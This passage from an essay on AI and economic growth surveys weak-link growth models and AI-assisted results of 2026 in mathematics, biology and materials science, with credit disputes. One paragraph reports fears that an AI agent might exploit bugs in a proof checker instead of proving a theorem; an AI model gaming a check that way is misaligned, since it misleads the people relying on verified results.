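Mathematics was the most likely exception to their argument, because it needs little besides reasoning and a computer can check the results. Their prediction was also about whole research jobs, and proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. So what happened in 2026 is evidence against the general claim that ordinary work will be automated first, but much weaker evidence against the claim about medical scientists.

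Erdil and Barnett's task list is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the eight tasks they say need more than reasoning, only three plainly need hands: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. Others, such as planning and directing studies, need the ability to manage a long project, which an AI could acquire without a body. AI research is an even better candidate for early automation because salaries are high, failed experiments harm nobody, there are few regulations, and AI companies know the work well.

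The productivity figures fit Erdil and Barnett's view better. Hiring Lab reports that US total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and that capital spending, including spending on AI, added more to output per hour in 2025 than efficiency gains did. We would expect this if AI first affects the economy through investment, but the figures cover only one year and predate the theorems of 2026.

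### Weak links in the past

Jones and Tonetti use official productivity data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, making anything requires a fixed set of tasks, and people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the tasks are weak links.

A firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The switch brings no gain by itself. If a baker who mixes dough costs $150 a day, and a mixing machine has just fallen to $150, the bakery saves nothing on the first day. It gains later, because the machine improves every year and the baker hardly does. This gives

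TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (rate at which machines improve − rate at which people improve)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and other changes, such as resources moving to better or worse uses. For American private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at about −0.1% a year, capital's share at 0.35 and the gap between machines and people at 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the actual TFP growth of 1.2% a year.

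They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In that case, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. A bakery that kept getting better mixers but still shaped its loaves by hand would soon spend almost nothing on mixing, so further improvements to mixers would make almost no difference. In the calculation, capital's share of income falls to nearly zero, compared with the actual 42% in 2023.

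The result depends heavily on how many tasks firms automated, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT. It listed essential tasks in each industry and judged how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms actually automated tasks half as quickly as estimated, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1, and most of the evidence for the result disappears. Changing the elasticity matters less, but the 87% still becomes 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134% at 0.5, which would mean that TFP fell.

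The headline figure has also changed between versions. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti had "essentially all" TFP growth disappearing. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The March draft gives the 87% figure. Automation contributed nothing under another definition in the same draft, which counts only the moment of switching.

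Automation's contribution to growth depends on research, because somebody had to invent the better machines. In the second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper, new ideas drive those improvements. Their accounting also suggests that research becomes more valuable as automation spreads. If machines did all the work, capital's share would be 1 instead of 0.35. The same yearly improvement in machines would then raise TFP by about 3.5% a year instead of 1.2%, so research at the historical pace would raise productivity nearly three times as fast.

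### Why automated research speeds growth only slowly

Jones and Tonetti also use the weak-link model to simulate the future, beginning with an extreme case in which software becomes unlimited and free. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. If all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, became unlimited and free, output would rise by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

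One argument for a low elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs comes from the history of computers. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing easily replaced other inputs, businesses would have moved more of their spending to it as it became cheaper.

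The 19% gain applies if the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be about 78% by Trammell and Korinek's ceiling formula. The actual gain would probably lie between the two.

In the full simulations, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. One simulation assumes that machines improve as they have in American business as a whole. The other assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

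| | Like American business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | income becomes infinite, but only after about two centuries | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
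| If people always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at today's rate. For about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task. In the revised figures Jones presented in his May talk, the faster simulation reaches 13% growth by 2040.

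Automating research raises growth so slowly here because the economy pays for research with its ordinary output. The weak links that slow the rest of the economy therefore slow research just as much, so automation can't speed up research first. Ideas also get harder to find, at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. And each new idea mostly improves machines at tasks they already do cheaply, where further improvement adds little.

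In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, each 1% rise in total output eventually funds research that raises output per person by another 0.95%. Because this is less than 1%, growth doesn't explode. It rises towards a steady 19% a year, but so slowly that it is still only 2.5% in 2075. In the faster simulation, the research raises output per person by about 2%, so growth explodes, but the last weak links still delay this for decades.

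### The critics

Other growth models fitted to data use higher elasticities between tasks than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists three such models, with values between 0.5 and 0.67. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because the published estimates, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, measure how easily machines replace workers overall. Those estimates include the effect of automating new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. This is a good reason to go below the published estimates, but it doesn't determine how far below.

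The choice of elasticity has large effects. At 0.67, unlimited free cognitive work would more than double output instead of raising it 19%. At 0.5, if nothing else changes in the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a research loop strength of about 1.3. That would be strong enough for growth to explode eventually, though it could still take a long time.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that mainly improves AI. Its formula for how research produces ideas comes from decades when people did the research, and AI may make it easier to combine old results and choose good experiments. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a separate kind of worker, whose numbers grow with investment, because slow-growing human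 labour limits growth in the model.

Coey also points out that ideas in the model improve all machine tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, so companies would have a strong incentive to do this. But they already had that incentive between 1950 and 2023, and the historical rate of automation includes whatever they achieved. For this objection to change the forecast much, AI has to make companies better at removing bottlenecks than they were, not just more eager to remove them.

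Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He says Jones's model would produce this growth under his own assumptions, so he disagrees with Jones mainly about when machines will be able to do general physical work. Jones thinks people will probably keep some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade, and AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of Jones's examples that growth requires. After that, he argues, it hardly matters how badly human tasks limit output, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy.

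He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they still hadn't replaced most drivers more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. That example applies better to a single-purpose technology than to a robot that can learn any job, but the productivity data don't yet show an effect from any such robot.

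This dispute is about how long the economy takes to reach full automation. A post-AGI economy has, by definition, already removed nearly all the human weak links, so the 2.5% growth in 2075 is for an economy that isn't yet post-AGI. When machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, they can multiply as in Binder's calculations, and research adds to growth by improving the machines.

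## Discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Every growth model that includes automated research assumes that machines can do research, and the strongest evidence that they can now comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 2026 AI systems helped settle several problems that people had worked on for decades, but the AI's share of the work varied a lot. To judge its contribution, we need to know who chose each problem, who had the main idea and who worked out the proof.

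Most of these proofs exist in Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move and are used to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in finite time. A real fluid can't do that, so a singularity would show where the equations stop describing real fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

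*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI's account of its solution (2026), begins on 1 September, when staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems and some easier ones, including a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a flow. Nearly 100 agents, each a copy of the model that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, found a singularity in the Euler case in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

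The official problem has four versions. Two ask for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and the other two ask for an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's staff gave different versions to separate groups of agents, and later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. After about 88 hours, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had an example of a breakdown with an outside force. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

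The example is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations, including those for acceleration, pressure and viscosity, become enormous, but they cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

The successful effort produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), or around 13 million per agent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost "millions of dollars". People chose the problem, allocated the computing power and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone contributing a mathematical idea, which makes this close to an autonomous discovery, although "little human direction" understates the role of a team that kept redirecting thousands of agents.

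### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a related problem for about a year as a private collaboration. Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts omitted the external force from the equations, assuming it did not affect whether a flow could break down. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might be a way to break the equations.

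As the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains, the construction adds a small, localised ripple that varies much faster than the flow around it. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple takes over, and the construction then adds a still finer one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could do this only with rough forces. On 15 August, with a lot of help from AI models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge made it work with a smooth force for the Euler equations. Buckmaster says the first AI-written proof was the most horrendous he had ever read. It passed the Lean check a week later.

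Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was trying to use a force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not have chosen that approach in a few days. He and Alpöge had also put all their drafts into Codex. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply been given the problem, and that he learned only later in the conversation that a team had been involved.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

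Using a force is weak evidence of copying, because two of the four official versions allow a force and OpenAI assigned agents to both of those. The two constructions also look different, at least in outline: one is a single collapsing vortex and the other is a series of ever finer ripples. But the rumour did help OpenAI by suggesting that a famous problem was within reach, which is useful to know before spending millions of dollars on it. Nobody outside the company can check what its model learned from.

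The dispute matters more for credit than for whether AI can make discoveries. Even if the agents had benefited from the Euler work, they still had to get from there to Navier–Stokes, where viscosity works against a breakdown, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done that.

### Navier–Stokes without the force

They did it on 20 November without any outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero is a smooth force, so a breakdown without a force also settles the version that allows one, but the reverse does not hold.

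People supplied the strategy this time. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as one of the routes that experts expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The researchers used AI heavily to carry this out, and the proof has a Lean version.

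On the same day, Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of breakdown in the Euler equations without a force, which OpenAI says its agents had also found in September. Tao called the Euler paper readable. He thought the Navier–Stokes paper had a clear overall strategy but still needed a proper write-up.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers to a function now called the Riemann zeta function. He hypothesized that all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on a single line. If they do, the count of primes up to any large number stays as close as possible to a simple formula.

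In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Alpöge announced a complete proof that he had found with Claude. It also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then went far beyond what he could do himself, partly in areas of number theory he doesn't know well. For example, the argument needs long chains of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested how long they should be. The work took about six weeks.

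*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three parts:

1. Number theory shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x can't rise much above the square root of x, across long ranges of large x.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so no such zero exists.
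3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part.

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library certified the proof within about a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several programs checked the reasoning.

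Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematical language, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. So two days after the announcement, people knew that the hypothesis was true but still had no readable account of the hardest part of the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

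In 1974 Pierre Deligne proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems, in two papers totaling more than 150 pages. Alpöge suggested in a footnote that a well-chosen plus or minus sign might give a direct proof. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026), GPT-6 Astra turned this suggestion into a proof within about a day, with a core under six pages long. The proof's main estimate uses an inequality taught to undergraduates. The AI wrote the whole paper, working from Alpöge's idea.

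### VP versus VNP

P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version, which researchers have since treated as an easier problem to work on before the original.

A grid of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger square grids, both are sums of the same products, except that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut through cancellation. For a 50-by-50 grid, the standard method finds the determinant in about 42,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take roughly a million billion steps.

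VP is the class of formulas that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. VNP contains VP and includes the permanent. The two classes are different if the permanent can't be computed with so few operations, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that they are different, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

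n to the power c × (log n)^(1/3)

where n is the size of the grid and c is a constant. The power itself keeps rising, so it eventually passes any fixed power, but it rises very slowly. To double the power, n has to increase to n⁸. In OpenAI's slightly weaker version, with a fourth root instead of a cube root, n has to increase to n¹⁶. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true difficulty of the permanent could still be anywhere in a very wide range.

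This was still a large advance. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody had proved in more than forty years that the permanent needs more than roughly n² log n steps. Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author and is accompanied by 73,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that an internal version of Claude found the proof for the problem Valiant had chosen, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

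Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the result went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that solving P versus NP would still need new methods, and complexity theorists disagree about how close a proof is.

When two groups reach the same result at almost the same time, it is harder to credit either group's particular skill. In July two teams proved the same theorem about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone copying an encrypted message. Their papers appeared three hours and 18 minutes apart. The teams had worked separately, but UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that both started from the same talk, used the same AI model and credited it with the central idea. The researchers found a good question, and the model seems to have given both teams the same answer.

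That doesn't mean anyone with an AI subscription could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage (2026) concludes that Alpöge's success surely came partly from skill at directing AI and partly from access to better models and more computing power.

### Finding a proof and checking one

AI can also write computer-checked versions of theorems that people have already proved. This automates checking but gives much less evidence about whether AI can come up with new ideas. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this work from original discovery, since both end in a large Lean file.

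Part of the Riemann proof's 17 million lines, perhaps a large part, translates theorems that people had already proved, so its length doesn't measure how much Claude discovered. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that the proof's files directly depend only on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so Alpöge and Claude had to prove in Lean everything else that the argument uses. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results among these. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to other parts of mathematics.

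OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project spent 88 hours finding a result and then 17 hours translating it. The distinction between finding and translating matters for forecasts of research because an economy that could only check what people had already proved would soon run out of work.

### Why this field came first

A low success rate matters much less when attempts can be checked quickly and exactly. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem each time it tries. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, it is over 99% likely to succeed at least once. An expert who needs a week to check each attempt would take nearly a century to check them all, while a computer that needs a minute for each would finish in three and a half days.

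Earlier AI systems used the same principle to search for computer programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve wrote many programs, scored each one automatically and built on the best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 mathematical problems and matched them on 36. A more recent system proposes steps of a proof and checks each one in Lean. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

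Exact checking also makes very long arguments possible. A 17-million-line proof with one mistake per million lines would contain 17 mistakes, any of which could invalidate it. Lean lets thousands of agents build on each other's results without trusting each other.

Easy checking doesn't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument before anyone translated it into Lean, so Lean confirmed the result but didn't guide the search. Checking probably helped during training, because developers can train AI on many problems that a computer can mark. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and AI is unusually persistent. In May an OpenAI model used known tools to disprove Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician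 Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer than people "without getting overwhelmed".

Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had agreed on the Lean statement in advance. It would be harder for a theorem about a concept that an AI had just invented.

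The checking program can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it was one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof.

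### Solving and understanding

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao warned that AI solutions to major open problems could hold back the mathematics around them. He gave Navier–Stokes as his example.

Engineers already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so Tao expected a solution to make little practical difference. Mathematicians valued the problem because working on it produced new methods. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances. Such a solution later came from an effort that OpenAI describes as a way to evaluate its new model.

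The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. By that standard, nobody yet understands the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. By Buzzard's standard it isn't, because a list of true theorems leaves most of the work undone. Persiflage also treats understanding as the goal but is more optimistic than Tao about the future. Persiflage thinks mathematicians who want personal glory from proving theorems may be in the wrong place or time, but those who want to understand have a lot to look forward to.

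The short proof of Deligne's theorem supports the optimists. A proof that nobody had fully understood led within a day to one that a mathematician can read in an afternoon. However, the short proof grew out of a footnote by a human, Alpöge, who could write it because he understood the idea behind it. The 17 million lines of Lean would have been much harder to learn from on their own.

How much an explanation matters depends on the field. A drug that cures a disease is valuable even if nobody knows why it works, but much of the value of a proof in pure mathematics lies in what people learn from it. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where an answer without an explanation is worth unusually little.

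## Discoveries in the laboratory sciences

AI systems can now propose enzymes, drugs and materials within hours, but testing them means making them and running experiments, which takes anywhere from a few hours to several years. This makes the results harder to judge than the mathematical proofs of 2026, since a computer can check a proof on its own. Scientists still dispute some of the laboratory results because the confirmation is incomplete or because someone says the result isn't new.

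### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

CRISPR gene editing goes back to someone noticing an odd repeating stretch in the DNA of certain bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) cites this history and describes another odd repeat, which Claude agents found in viruses that infect bacteria.

The scientists had given the agents one task, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins) for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes against viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions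 recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and produced 19 reports for people to read.

An agent made the finding during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that an ordinary computer search could have missed the repeats because it sorts DNA by features its designers chose in advance. A human expert can notice other features, but nobody can read billions of sequences.

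Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It consists of a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

The laboratory evidence is thin so far. Human scientists at Anthropic found that infected cells copy the array into separate short RNAs, which in published data made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus probably uses the repeats for something, but the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The comparison with CRISPR is based only on the layout, because ART has none of the genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby. Anthropic says that every known system with ART's combination of features can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART further, but it isn't evidence that ART can edit genes.

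Accounts of what people contributed differ. Anthropic's announcement mentions only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report, which says that nobody intervened during the search, but that afterwards the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The search was therefore close to autonomous, although people chose its subject, reverse transcriptases, a family that has already produced useful tools. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

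### The claim from Copenhagen

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched his team's unpublished work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, in viruses with unusually large genomes, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year.

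Mestre worries that Anthropic used his conversations to train later models. He doesn't accuse the company of taking his work deliberately and says he can't prove a connection. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

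The agent probably spotted the pattern in the DNA sequence itself. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show it examining the DNA directly, and they traced its reaction to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This doesn't explain why the agent was looking beside that particular enzyme, and a hint from earlier work would have helped most with that choice. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic.

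If the agents had no hint, finding the repeats second is almost as good evidence of their ability as finding them first. It makes the result less valuable, though, because specialists would have published it eventually. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems.

A different criticism would apply even if nobody had seen the repeats before. James O'Donnell's article *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (published in Japanese by MIT Technology Review as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*) separates three steps, which are finding an odd sequence, working out what the enzyme does, and getting it to do something useful. Anthropic's agents took the first step. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist said this step is often the easy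 part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed that view. O'Donnell still thinks that narrowing down a huge list of candidates is valuable, and he wants clearer standards for calling something a discovery.

Some philosophers think discovery requires capacities that no AI has at present, such as awareness of one's own thinking. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this and tie discovery to how successfully a person or system deals with gaps in knowledge. On that view, it is natural to credit the agents with closing a small gap by finding that the repeats exist and sit beside this enzyme. A much larger gap, what the repeats are for, is still open.

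### A robot laboratory for yeast

Ross King built Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast genes in 2009, and later a second, Eve, to look for drugs. His group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now connected Eve to large language models and software for logical reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a loop in which the system picks a question about baker's yeast, recommends an experiment, evaluates the outcome and uses it to choose the next one.

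The researchers decided that the system should work on yeast and gave it the yeast genome, a description of yeast metabolism and the results of earlier studies. King says people are still essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the broader meaning of results. Eve is around level 3 on the six-level scale from the opening section. It has more freedom than Adam had in choosing questions, but only within a subject that people gave it.

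Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, who ran the project, reported its findings in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. Spermine, a compound that cells make naturally, slows yeast growth much more when extra glutamate is present. Aminoadipate, which yeast uses to make one of its amino acids, partly protects it against formic acid. These findings are better confirmed than ART's, because the system measured the effects it had predicted in living cells and the journal's reviewers examined the work.

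The results are small, however. They add to what specialists know about yeast metabolism, but most other biologists would have no reason to notice them. Yeast is also about the easiest organism for a robot to study, since it grows overnight in a plastic dish and biologists have described its genes in unusual detail.

### An old drug for a common eye disease

In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, released a paper on Robin, a system of AI agents that had proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration. The disease is a major cause of vision loss in older people. Light-sensitive cells in the eye continually shed worn-out parts, which a layer of cells behind them normally swallows.

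Robin's agents read the literature and proposed that a drug could help by making the clearing cells swallow more. They also suggested drugs to try and a way to test them in cultured cells. People ran the tests and gave the data to Robin, which analysed it and proposed another round. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin then suggested a follow-up experiment on how the drug works. The experiment showed higher activity in the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, which could itself be a target for future drugs.

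FutureHouse says that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the paper's main text, and that the project took a small team two and a half months. By the usual definition this is close to an autonomous discovery, though people chose the disease and did all the lab work.

It is harder to say how new the discovery was. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. But biologists already used related drugs to grow these eye cells, and researchers had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form, in which leaky blood vessels damage the retina. So Robin connected a known drug to a disease close to its existing uses. That can be very useful, since a drug with a safety record reaches patients sooner than a new molecule. However, the paper's evidence came from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there fail in people.

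FutureHouse released its next system, Kosmos, in November 2025 through Edison Scientific, a company it had set up. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, then reads papers and writes analysis code for up to 12 hours. It does no laboratory work. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. The figure was above 80% for statements from data analysis or the literature, but only 58% for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Three of the seven findings its developers highlighted reproduced results that human researchers already had but Kosmos hadn't read. The low accuracy of its interpretations matters most here, because ART also lacked the ability to interpret.

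### Forty-one disputed materials

An older case in materials science had almost the opposite problem to ART's. The AI made a great many materials, and the dispute was over what they were.

Late in 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME proposed more than two million new crystals and predicted that about 380,000 of them were stable enough to exist. As Uzwyshyn recounts, a robot laboratory at Berkeley then tried to make some predicted materials, mixing, heating and measuring on its own. After 17 days it reported success with 41 of 58 targets. People had chosen the targets using databases of computed materials. Software chose the recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and tried another when the first failed.

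To identify each product, the laboratory fired X-rays at the powder, and software compared the resulting pattern with the one theory predicted. The chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Their main objection was that it had mistaken disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. For example, two metals predicted to alternate in fixed positions may be mixed at random in the real sample. The two versions can give very similar X-ray patterns, but chemists may have known the random one for decades. Palgrave and Schoop thought this had happened in about two thirds of the reported successes.

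Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, accepted that a person could have analysed the samples more carefully. He defended the main achievement, that robots could plan and carry out the syntheses at all. Both sides can be right, because the robots worked fast, making dozens of compounds in under three weeks, but the claim of discovery depended on identifying those compounds, which was the step the software did worst.

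Uzwyshyn sees the dispute as science working as it should. But human chemists took months to settle what the robots had produced in 17 days, and a laboratory that worked a hundred times faster would need a much better way of checking its results.

### A paper that passed peer review

Machine learning experiments are computer programs, so an AI system can run them from start to finish without a robot. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers, runs experiments this way. The first version appeared in 2024, and *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

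The system comes up with an idea and searches the literature to see whether it is new. It writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results and writes a complete paper, which an automated reviewer scores. The first version cost under $15 per paper. The later version tries many variations of an experiment at once and develops the more promising ones.

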